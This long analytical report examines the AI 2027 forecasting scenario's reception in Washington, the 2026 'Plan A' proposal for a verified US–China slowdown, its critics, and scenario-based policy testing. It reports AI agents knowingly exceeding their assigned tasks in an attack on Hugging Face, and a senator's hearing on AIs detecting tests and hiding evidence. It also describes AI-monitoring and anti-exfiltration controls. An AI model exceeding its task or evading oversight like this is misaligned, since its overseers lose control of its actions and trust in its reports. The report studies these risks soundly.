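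Neither ending supports the simple version of the charge, that the scenario makes a case for racing. In the race ending, the committee's fear of losing its lead over DeepCent leads to the deaths of nearly everyone in both countries. A reader who concluded from this ending that the United States should hurry missed its point.

In the slowdown ending, by contrast, OpenBrain can stop because it is ahead, and the United States comes out on top. A reader could reasonably conclude that America should get as far ahead as possible, pause briefly near the end, and then win. AI 2027 presents this as its happy ending, whatever reservations its authors have about it.

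Vance's worry is also close to the problem the authors couldn't solve when they tried to write a longer slowdown. He asked whether China would pause too, and the same question divides the committee in the story. His answer leaves out the danger from America's own AI. He feared AI under Chinese control, but in the race ending neither government controls its AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues answered part of the charge in advance, in a footnote to the scenario. They deny mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and add that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". That makes their intent clear, but Gyges's complaint is about how people read the scenario. Their defence of the spy plot is that they think it likely. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours it was "quite plausible" that China would steal an American company's model, because this kind of industrial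 espionage happens all the time. Forecasters shouldn't leave out a likely event just because some readers will draw the wrong lesson from it.

The forecasting group chose how much space to give the theft, and Harms thinks the plot hardly needs it. The tabletop exercise starts after the theft, so any congressional staffers who played could not decide to avoid the race, which was already under way when the session began.

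Gyges's weakest claim is that readers broadly took the scenario this way, which rests on one interview. The people in Washington who talked about a race with China didn't need AI 2027 to suggest it. At the June 2025 hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said the United States was in a new Cold War and compared AI to the space race. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, warned that America could fail by letting fear slow it down so much that China overtook it.

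Another witness at that hearing, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, separated two ideas that Gyges thinks AI 2027 conflated. He told members that the United States was in two races. One is an ordinary contest with China for economic and military advantage, which he wanted America to win, and the other is the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". His proposals for the second race were a classified programme to test whether AI systems could escape human control, and a narrow dialogue with Beijing if dangerous systems seemed close. Nearly everything in AI 2027 is consistent with Beall's distinction, but the scenario never states it so plainly, and a busy official might have found the distinction more useful than the plot.

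### What would count as influence

That an official read a text is much easier to establish than that it changed what the official did. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- An official or a government document cites the text, or uses an idea that appears nowhere else.
- An official's position changes after reading it, in the direction that the text would push a reader.
- Someone who took part in a decision says that the text mattered.
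- No other event explains the change as well.

AI 2027's influence on officials is harder to trace than that of most policy papers because it recommended nothing. If a think tank proposes a licensing scheme and a senator introduces one, people can compare the two. The ideas most particular to AI 2027, such as neuralese and a committee of executives and officials running a single AI company, are not an obvious basis for a bill. Officials now talk about superintelligence, but the word is much older than the scenario, so they may not have taken it from AI 2027.

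Vance's record since May 2025 gives a rough check on the second kind of evidence. In July, he was among the guests interviewed on stage at "Winning the AI Race", the event where the administration launched its AI Action Plan, according to Fortune (2025). In August, he still doubted predictions of mass job losses and thought that worrying about AI distracted people from trade and immigration, as NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job* (2025) reports. Nothing in his record from these months suggests that reading the scenario had changed his mind about much.

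His tone changed in April 2026. Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* describes a call on which he told the heads of the largest AI companies that they needed to work together. New models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and he feared cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Mint partly attributes his concern to a White House briefing on what the latest models could do. The administration had talked mostly about beating China and removing obstacles, but it then began to consider formal oversight of the most advanced models.

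A briefing on a real system explains this better than a story Vance had read almost a year earlier. His fears were also narrower than the scenario's, since he talked about cyberattacks on local services, not AI taking over. The scenario may have made him quicker to take the briefing seriously, and Alexander had predicted that hacking would be the first AI skill to frighten people. But that correct prediction isn't evidence that the scenario influenced Vance, and only he could say whether he thought of AI 2027 during the briefing.

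Marcus goes much further, claiming that many of the scenario's talking points now appear in Washington's, that the White House takes its cues from a few popular podcasts, and that the country has built its entire AI policy around a fantasy. He cites no document or official to support this. He also had a grievance against the podcasts he names, which wouldn't let him reply to the scenario.

Podcasts do have a link to the White House through David Sacks, Trump's influential adviser on AI. He co-hosts *All-In*, one of the podcasts that Marcus names, which also hosted the "Winning the AI Race" event. But Sacks is unlikely to have been persuaded by AI 2027. When Mythos alarmed his colleagues, he said on the show that people were treating it like an existential threat, and that he didn't think it was one as long as they used such tools to strengthen their defences. If the White House had based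 its policy on the scenario, it would have had to ignore the part in which AI kills everyone.

### The alarm of September 2026

Congress became much more worried about AI in the second week of September 2026. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traces this to a post on 8 September by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there. Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also some Republicans, called for action.

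The other cause was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Earlier in the year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into its systems. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes a rush of letters and proposals in the days after Coxon's post, and Solender reports more.

| Members of Congress | What they proposed or did |
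|---|---|
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | A bill requiring a "kill switch" that a person can use to shut an AI system down |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |
| Ro Khanna (Democrat) | A federal regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation |
| Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), with support from Ted Cruz (Republican) | A bill requiring developers to test models with government experts for nuclear and biological risks |
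| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Separate letters to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack |
| Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Urgent talks with China on safety guardrails and testing |
| Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | A select committee on AI |
| Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | A special session of Congress on AI |

Some of this was under way before Coxon resigned. Sanders announced his plan for a ban on 3 September, five days before the post, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose one. Lieu had also discussed a select committee with the House Democratic leader the week before. Coxon's post therefore seems to have spread concern from a few members to dozens.

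None of the press accounts of that week credits AI 2027. Sanders, who went furthest, had been relying on other sources. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that at a panel in April he cited the 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and AI executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The panel also discussed Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

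AI 2027 had been public for seventeen months by then, but two other details suggest that it hadn't made a lasting impression on most members. Sam Silverman, an adviser on technology and politics, told the reporters that this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That is one adviser's impression, but lawmakers and aides of both parties gave Sanger and Volz a similar account in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. They said that until that week, AI had mattered to many members mainly because voters disliked datacentres.

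The scenario could still have influenced Coxon through other people. He had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, where researchers had played the tabletop exercise, and the team had given a talk at OpenAI. His "end of the decade" also roughly matches when people die in the scenario's race ending. But AI safety researchers feared extinction long before 2025, and Coxon could have learned this fear from colleagues like Hubinger. Indirect influence is hard to prove or rule out, and without a statement from Coxon or someone like him, it remains only a possibility.

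These events also resemble the plot of AI 2027, in which a leak from inside the company brings the danger to public attention and forces the government to act. In September 2026, people inside a company did much the same openly. This counts a little in favour of the scenario as a forecast, but the members who reacted to Coxon may never have read it.

One firm result of the alarm for the group was that Kokotajlo testified on 30 September to Hawley's Senate subcommittee, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. AI 2027 had helped make him someone senators hear from in a crisis, though his past at OpenAI must have helped too.

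Even so, a senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme forecasts usually undermine their own credibility. Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying. The House had four working days left before the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow datacentre bill. Cruz said on television that "this is scary stuff" but also shared posts asking whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave had been his own.

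### Trump's answer

President Trump took the opposite view that week. When a reporter asked him on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and added that his concern was what would happen if the United States didn't win. He said that America was well ahead of China and that he looked forward to a state dinner for Xi Jinping, China's leader, but he didn't suggest a deal with Xi on AI. His main step on safety until then had been an executive order in early summer that invited companies to submit new models, except open-source ones, for a voluntary 30-day review.

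Trump's view affects how much influence the scenario could have, because other officials wait for him. Michael Garcia, who left a senior policy job at the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that there is "a fear of getting ahead of the president". Former officials said that some people in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but didn't want to cross him. Garcia had also seen technology executives call Trump to complain about proposed policies, which the administration then changed or dropped. AI 2027 could therefore have persuaded many people below the president without any visible effect on policy.

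By the end of the month the White House had at least changed its vocabulary. On 29 September it issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and announced an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance among its members. His decisions there will be better evidence of what he took from AI 2027 than his few sentences to Douthat.

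## The 2026 move from prediction to recommendation

AI 2027 laid out what the forecasting group feared without telling officials what the group wanted them to do. The group had talked about publishing recommendations since 2025. Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety centre Constellation who had worked closely with the group, described the difficulty in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on its blog. Some proposals look great, he wrote, until someone traces their effects through a detailed story, a test he called "scenario scrutiny". He told hostile readers to wait a couple of months for a "positive vision for AGI", which he said they would find much easier to attack.

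The group published that vision on 9 July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, after spending most of its time on it for a year. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. It describes what they think should happen and consider plausible enough to aim for. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040, so the year in the title is a goal, not anyone's modal or median forecast.

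Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending "what would actually be good" even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Scott Alexander remembers that Kokotajlo also wanted Plan A to serve as a floor, so that when a politician proposes a datacentre ban or a job retraining programme, people can ask where it leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. Alexander wrote less of this scenario than of AI 2027, and the team didn't list him as a co-author, partly so that he could discuss it more freely. He explains how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

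### A deal that doesn't depend on trust

The story begins much like AI 2027. AI dominates the presidential election of 2028, and the government sees an intelligence explosion coming, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. American officials want to slow down but fear that China would then pull ahead. The president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China agrees. The scenario presents this as believable because China's leaders share many of these fears and are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

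In this story the United States makes only good decisions, because the authors decided that it would. They try to have every other country behave as it really would, which includes cheating when cheating pays. Each government therefore has to be able to see what the other's chips are doing:

1. The two governments take control of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries can check that they sell only to licensed customers.
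2. They find the existing chips. Most are in enormous datacentres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to the rest. The authors expect to find 98.5%.
3. They move all these chips into licensed datacentres. Each country's auditors check the equipment that monitors the other's chips.

The monitoring equipment isn't ready, but the authors think engineers could finish it in one to two years. Kokotajlo discussed the cost in an interview recorded in late July. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new datacentre. A University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, gives this part of the plan some independent support. It also found workable ways to check compliance with AI agreements, but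 expected severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

The paper assumes that China hides the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The paper calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

### Making cheating expensive

Inspections only reveal cheating, so the plan adds a punishment. The United States builds its new datacentres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If one country starts a secret intelligence explosion, the other stops the messages and destroys the datacentres. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. The datacentres are in third countries so that destroying them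 wouldn't mean bombing a rival's own territory and starting a world war.

The threat covers computing power that countries add after signing the deal. Without the threat, both countries would resume racing with far more chips than before if the deal collapsed. The threat is meant to return them to roughly where they started.

### A slow decade with very fast growth

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba keep training and selling AI under the deal, but the two governments cap its capabilities and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts, and use vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. The plan doesn't rely on the systems being trustworthy. People keep them in guarded datacentres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Since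 nobody gains much by racing, developers also have little reason to adopt neuralese, so people can still read the systems' reasoning.

The companies must publish how they build their systems, including their training methods and the activity of their research datacentres. Model weights and customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo wants outsiders to be able to spot dangerous practices and see what values a company is putting into its AI. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain's secrecy keeps nearly everybody from acting in time.

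Most people lose their jobs anyway, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. Everybody receives a citizen's dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars adjusted for steeply falling prices. That is six doublings in two years, while the countries in the story limit economic growth to one doubling a year, so growth alone can't explain the increase. The authors tie the dividend to computing power, and much of the rise must come from that choice or from the price adjustment. The idea that the owners of AI should share the proceeds with the people it replaces doesn't depend on these sums.

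The group wants to finish within a decade or two, rather than go slower still, for several reasons. Treaties break down, and Alexander points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The hidden 1.5% of chips would eventually become dangerous, and better technology might one day let a university laboratory train a dangerous system.

In 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Alexander says the scenario has superintelligence follow soon afterwards mainly for narrative reasons, and that he would let the AIs take until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure. The group also moved its ideas about dividing up other galaxies into an epilogue because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington.

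### Four other branches

The scenario also sketches what happens if the United States chooses differently in 2029. Zvi describes these branches in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, which also collects dozens of responses:

- In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI projects to gain time.
- Plan C resembles the slowdown ending of AI 2027. The leading American project spends its lead on safety.
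- In Plan D, companies race to superintelligence, much as they do now.
- Plan S shuts down advanced AI development.

The authors are sympathetic to Plan S but think a shutdown would be hard to agree on and unstable. The blog post *Executive summary* quotes their rule that someone should prefer the shutdown if they think the deal would last and that building more capable AI early on wouldn't help much with safety.

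The group doesn't expect to get Plan A, its first choice. The Japanese site Timewell (2026) reports that the group gave Plan A a 3% to 15% chance and Plan D, the most likely, 25% to 50%. 80,000 Hours gives the range for Plan A "or something like it" as 5% to 20%. The looser definition may explain the difference, but Kokotajlo had also changed his own estimate by the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares that risk to Russian roulette. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

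### What the story now has to prove

AI 2027 had to show that each event was likely. Plan A has to show that a course of action would work if someone chose it, and that it would turn out better than the other choices. This makes a few steps in the story much more important. AI 2027 could be wrong about Taiwan and still be right about the danger, but Plan A fails if China would never sign an agreement or if inspectors couldn't detect cheating.

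Plan A can't prove any of this by assuming that America is wise. The critical essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that nobody can stress-test a policy by assuming the political transformation it requires. This criticism is fair if Plan A is supposed to show that such a deal is coming. It has less force if Plan A is a contingency plan for a president who already wants a deal and would need to know how to write one.

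One reviewer of the drafts objected to the mixture because he found it hard to tell which events were goals and which were included for realism. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates the two, but people who read only the story won't see it. A reader who disliked the 2040 handover, for example, couldn't tell whether the authors wanted it then or merely found it convenient.

Plan A is also much harder to check than AI 2027, which Lifland and Kokotajlo could compare with events as they happened. If no president offers China a deal, the forecasts for the 2030s can't be tested, including the 8% employment rate and the size of the dividend. If a president offers one and it fails, supporters could blame how governments carried it out. People can still check the forecasts that don't depend on the deal, such as whether AI dominates the 2028 election and how soon superintelligence arrives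 if nobody slows down.

### Would the deal hold?

Many critics doubted that the two governments would agree. A commenter called Yishan thought China might accept equality with the United States but not permanent inferiority, while others expected Americans to insist on staying ahead. Kyle Corbitt couldn't imagine Canadian voters welcoming thousands of Chinese datacentres on the grounds that Canada was easy to attack. Zvi replied that peace treaties often contain concessions that had looked impossible, and that few people in January 2020 would have predicted that year's lockdowns. These examples show that politics can change quickly in a crisis, but they give no reason to expect a change toward an agreement.

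Csaba Tóth, a reader of the announcement, raised a possibility it left out. If voters feared AI and disliked the companies making it, a president might take the companies over. He thought this would be easier to campaign on than a treaty with China.

The most detailed criticism came from Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff the group had built on. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he argues that the plan could make its own failure more dangerous. While the deal holds back better software, computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a 100-fold increase makes it about 25 times faster and a 10,000-fold increase about 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033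 and 14 hours in 2040. The companies would also have published algorithms that the deal forbids them to use, and anyone who broke the deal could start using them at once.

Davidson had raised this with the authors before publication, and the threat to destroy datacentres is their answer. He doubts it for three reasons:

- Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over.
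- The cheat might defend its datacentres or copy its models elsewhere before the attack.
- The other country might decide not to attack.

The last of these worries Davidson most. With nuclear weapons, fear of retaliation stops both sides from firing. Under Plan A, the honest country has to fire first, knowing that it will lose its own datacentres. It would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots to prevent a quick rebuild, and would lose its own in return. By then these would make up most of the physical economy in both countries. A president who hesitated for a few days might be too late. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval, which would remove the hesitation but require people to trust AI with an act of war.

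His objection matters more because, according to the critical essay, the group estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe is consistent with that estimate only if fewer than a third of such failures end in disaster. That is possible if the threat works or people stay cautious, but the group needs to defend that claim as carefully as it defends the inspections.

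Davidson would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but they would find it very hard to scrap datacentres that were making everyone rich. He concedes that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that bigger models that reason in English are probably safer than small ones that use neuralese. He leans towards his own version but is not sure of it, and he is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

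By the end of July, Kokotajlo had changed the order of the steps, telling 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that China's progress depends heavily on America's, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, the plan would be much easier to start because the government could begin without a treaty. But the president in the story proposes the deal because slowing down alone looks too dangerous, so Kokotajlo's change weakens one of the story's main premises less than three weeks after publication.

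### Is delay worth the cost?

People who don't expect superintelligence soon have little reason to support these recommendations. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to start, and described an "epistemic chasm" between the two sides. Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned about making today's systems safe if companies had paused in 2023. Larsen answered that the recommendation is to move quickly to AI as capable as the top human experts and pause only then. That corrects a misreading, but it doesn't address Tabarrok's broader argument that companies already have good commercial reasons to make AI safe.

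The writer Ramez Naam objected to the controls themselves. He accepted that the group meant to prevent authoritarianism but called its proposals profoundly authoritarian, and thought they violated the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and privacy. Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, arguing partly from scale. The group estimates that training one leading model on home devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, so governments have no need to monitor ordinary ones. It acknowledges that this could change if people bought many more devices. The reply addresses surveillance of private citizens more than the objection to governments deciding what companies may build.

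Nate Soares of MIRI thought the plan wasn't cautious enough. He called it the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written, because people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He hoped that trying it would at least persuade leaders to switch to a shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an earlier proposal, contains a full draft treaty for postponing superintelligence until someone can build it safely. It lists the costs, including the loss of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information and damage to industry and financial markets.

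Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought the critics were right if AI is a normal technology, but that if superintelligence is coming around 2030, Plan A is naive but less so than the alternatives. He didn't know which was true, and suggested that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Zvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, since people had already rushed past many such warning signs.

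Estimates of the danger differ even among people who worry about it. Members of the team put the chance that misaligned AI literally causes human extinction at 10% to 30%, according to *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* on the Hungarian news site Qubit. Kokotajlo has put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, and cutting that to 15% would justify enormous sacrifices. For someone who starts at 10%, a plan with a 15% risk may be no improvement.

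Qubit also repeats an anecdote Kokotajlo uses to argue for intervention. He asked about a hundred people, some 40% of them employees of leading AI companies, how big a lead the first company to automate its research would have, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. By a show of hands, the typical answers were three months and a third of the lead. This was an informal poll of one audience, but it suggests that many people in the industry don't expect the companies to slow down much voluntarily.

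### A different kind of reception

Plan A seems to have impressed specialists more than the public. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with parts of it but loved its emphasis on openness and on spreading AI widely. Marius Hobbhahn first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that this only showed how hard the problem was. Charlie Bullock liked the piece and joked that he wanted to begin his next draft bill with a novella set in Victorian London.

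The new scenario was harder for the general press to cover than AI 2027, because it had inspectors and a cap on economic growth instead of spies, a date and two memorable endings. Axios summed it up as a call to "slow everything down", which is roughly accurate but leaves out that the scenario's economy doubles every year. Semafor's writer said it read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside greed and politics, but thought the hopeful message might be a better sales pitch than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that "more savvy people" might turn it into something compelling.

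Nobody seems to have published visitor numbers for Plan A like those for AI 2027. Kokotajlo promoted Plan A in long interviews, and a fan made an unofficial visual novel of it, but there is no sign yet of anything like the AI 2027 video with 10 million views. Plan A did give its critics more substantive issues to argue about, though. Many discussed inspections, datacentres and treaties, whereas much of the debate about AI 2027 had been about a date.

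### The testimony of September 2026

After July the group moved towards shorter, more conventional advice. According to Timewell, it published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and a one-page policy summary in September. On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, which Josh Hawley chairs.

Kokotajlo's five-minute talk contains almost no story. It has no characters, invented companies or sequence of months. He doesn't name AI 2027 or Plan A, or mention China, which drives the plot of one scenario and is a party to the deal in the other. He comes closest to a scene when he says that people now manage AI systems as they would employees. Once companies automate research, he said, people will resemble the board of directors of a firm staffed entirely by AIs, and will depend on the AIs to explain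 what is happening.

AI 2027 had used a fictional example of AI misbehaviour, and Kokotajlo now used a real one, the attack on Hugging Face. He told the senators that about a thousand agents had taken part, that they knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks, and that they went ahead anyway, even though they had received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. He feared that people wouldn't notice similar behaviour in a year or two, because AIs increasingly know when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking, which could help them hide the evidence. Because the attack happened, it is better evidence than the fictional Agent-4 that AI systems can behave like this, but his claim that far more capable systems would succeed in hiding such behaviour is still a forecast.

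The first of his two recommendations was much more openness about the AI industry. He said there had been several rogue swarms, but METR could investigate only one incident and had only six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

The second was to move computing power away from automating AI research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for research and development, and he gave 10% as an example of a lower share. That would cut the computing power for research to a fifth of its current level. By the group's rough rule, which Davidson also used, an intelligence explosion would then run about three times slower, though Kokotajlo did not give the senators that figure. The companies would have 90% of their chips for customers and safety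 research instead of half, so they would have more to sell, and he expected prices to fall.

Both recommendations come from Plan A but leave out its treaty and its threat to destroy datacentres. A senator could write either into a bill without believing that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. Openness is useful in almost any future, and a limit on research computing wouldn't require an agreement with Beijing, although the limit also wouldn't bind rival countries.

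Kokotajlo also gave the senators a way to check whether companies were keeping their promises. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". If they did pace it, he said, the trend lines of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would bend downwards. Outsiders can check this prediction, unlike most of Plan A, but only if the companies publish the data that his first recommendation would require.

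## Whether narrative scenarios are a sound way to inform policy

Kokotajlo told the senators almost no story, but he says that writing stories has taught him a good deal about the future of AI. In mid-2025 the journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed him about the method for jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He gave these examples of how working through the future step by step brings up questions that the writer had missed:

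- For his 2021 post he had to imagine a year in which everyone talks to chatbots. He realised that people would ask the chatbots about their feelings, that companies might train them to give dull answers, and that users would then demand more personality.
- In an unpublished scenario that he wrote at OpenAI, one company pulled ahead. He saw that its rivals would then have a reason to call for safety rules and more openness.
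- In a war game for AI 2027, the players had their AIs build reliable lie detectors. Two countries could then question each other's leaders every day about plans to break a treaty, which made treaties far more credible. The president also used the lie detectors to test his own officials' loyalty, and this led to a coup and a countercoup.

The lie detectors are good evidence for his argument, since he says the group hadn't been thinking about them at all until a player suggested them. But an idea that comes up in a game may still be very unlikely, and the method is much better at finding possibilities than at judging how likely they are.

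Dates also make a story easier to argue about. Two people who each write a dated scenario can look for the first point where the scenarios differ, which shows them what they disagree about and when they will find out who was right. Scott Alexander wanted AI 2027 to provoke people into writing their own versions. Lunt, who thought the scenario was way off, did roughly that in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, publishing his own predictions so that others could hold him to them. But few people wrote a whole scenario. The group's contest for alternatives drew about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most of them were weak.

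Being able to check a forecast later is of limited use for policy, because the result may come after the decisions are made. If a warning leads people to prevent what it predicts, its forecast also turns out false. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog argued that being right doesn't bring lasting influence, citing the broker Peter Schiff, who warned of the American housing bubble from 2006. Television networks invited him constantly after the crash, then lost interest once people decided that his remedies, such as returning to gold, were those of a crank.

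### Testing policies against a story

The group thinks other people's proposals would also benefit from being worked through as scenarios. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) challenges anyone with a policy for AGI to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer should ask what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

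The group compares such a story to a builder's blueprint. A client can reasonably demand one from every firm that bids for a contract, without hiring every firm that supplies one. These are the weaknesses that the group expects a story to expose, with its own examples:

| Weakness | Example of a proposal | Problem that a story brings out |
|---|---|---|
| An appeal to values with little content | Develop AGI democratically, with many nations | Its author may not know what this would look like in practice |
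| A bad analogy | Retrain workers who lose their jobs, as after earlier inventions | General AI could also do the jobs they retrain for |
| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to AGI | China starts a crash programme, and the winner has no plan for its year in the lead |
| Optimistic assumptions | Sign an international safety agreement | Each country looks for ways to break out of it |
| Inconsistency | Pause before anyone builds a superhuman coder | Much of the technology for checking compliance doesn't exist yet |
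| Missing the main problem | Make AI companies liable for harm | Liability doesn't help OpenBrain choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead to DeepCent |

The group found an inconsistency in its own work while drafting what became Plan A. Its members had the United States and China agree to a pause, then noticed that the countries would have no reliable way to check on each other. They went back and added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to build the equipment for checking. This changed what they wanted governments to do now, so writing the story improved their advice. A good reviewer might have noticed the same gap in an ordinary policy paper, but it is easier to miss there because the author doesn't have to put events in order.

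The liability example is less convincing, because the answer depends on which story the tester chooses. Someone who mainly fears criminals misusing AI could write a story in which courts still work and liability makes companies more careful. The group concedes this, and says the test suits grand plans better than modest measures. For a modest measure, it suggests finding a story in which the measure matters, then asking how likely and how contrived that story is. That is sensible advice, but the tester can't judge how likely the story is from the story alone.

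One reader thought the equilibrium question was useless with a president like Trump, whose tariffs and export controls didn't seem to follow any nation's interests. Kokotajlo answered that the question is a sanity check. Needing a leader to act against his own incentives counts against a plan, he said, but its author can still argue that this particular leader probably will. Another reader pointed out that every story depends on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to pause, overrule or enforce, and that a plan fails if nobody has that authority.

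AI 2027 may not pass the equilibrium test. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee is jubilant at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. The reviewer for Inference thinks that great powers don't behave like this, because both sides fear losing the balance that deters nuclear war and would try to verify each other's abilities. If so, the scenario's leaders act against their interests at one of its most important points. Players in the group's tabletop exercise sometimes escalate too, but this is weak evidence about real presidents because the players risk nothing by escalating.

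### The arithmetic of a long story

A scenario with many steps can be improbable even if each step is likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
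| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

AI 2027 has far more than twenty steps, so it is unlikely to happen exactly as written. Kokotajlo acknowledged this to jasmi.news, calling the probability of literally this scenario "extremely small", but said he expects events to resemble it in many ways.

This is a reasonable defence because many of the steps don't matter. For example, the scenario has Vance winning the 2028 presidential election, which Kokotajlo says was simply the authors' best guess, but the argument about AI would be the same if someone else won. If only four of the ten steps in the example matter for the danger, the chance of all four happening is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41%. A policymaker needs this figure more than the 11%, but has to know which four steps to count. The AI Futures Project admits that a story doesn't make this clear, and that debates can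 get stuck on trivial details as a result.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, published soon after AI 2027 came out, Gary Marcus imagined eight critical developments, gave each a 5% chance, and treated them as independent. The chance of all eight is then about one in 26 billion, and he concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

His result depends almost entirely on two assumptions: that each development has a 5% chance, and that the eight are independent. If each had a 50% chance instead, the chance of all eight would be 0.4%. The developments also aren't independent, since an AI that automates coding makes the next advance easier. If the other seven would certainly follow from the first, the chance of all eight would be 5%, more than a billion times his figure.

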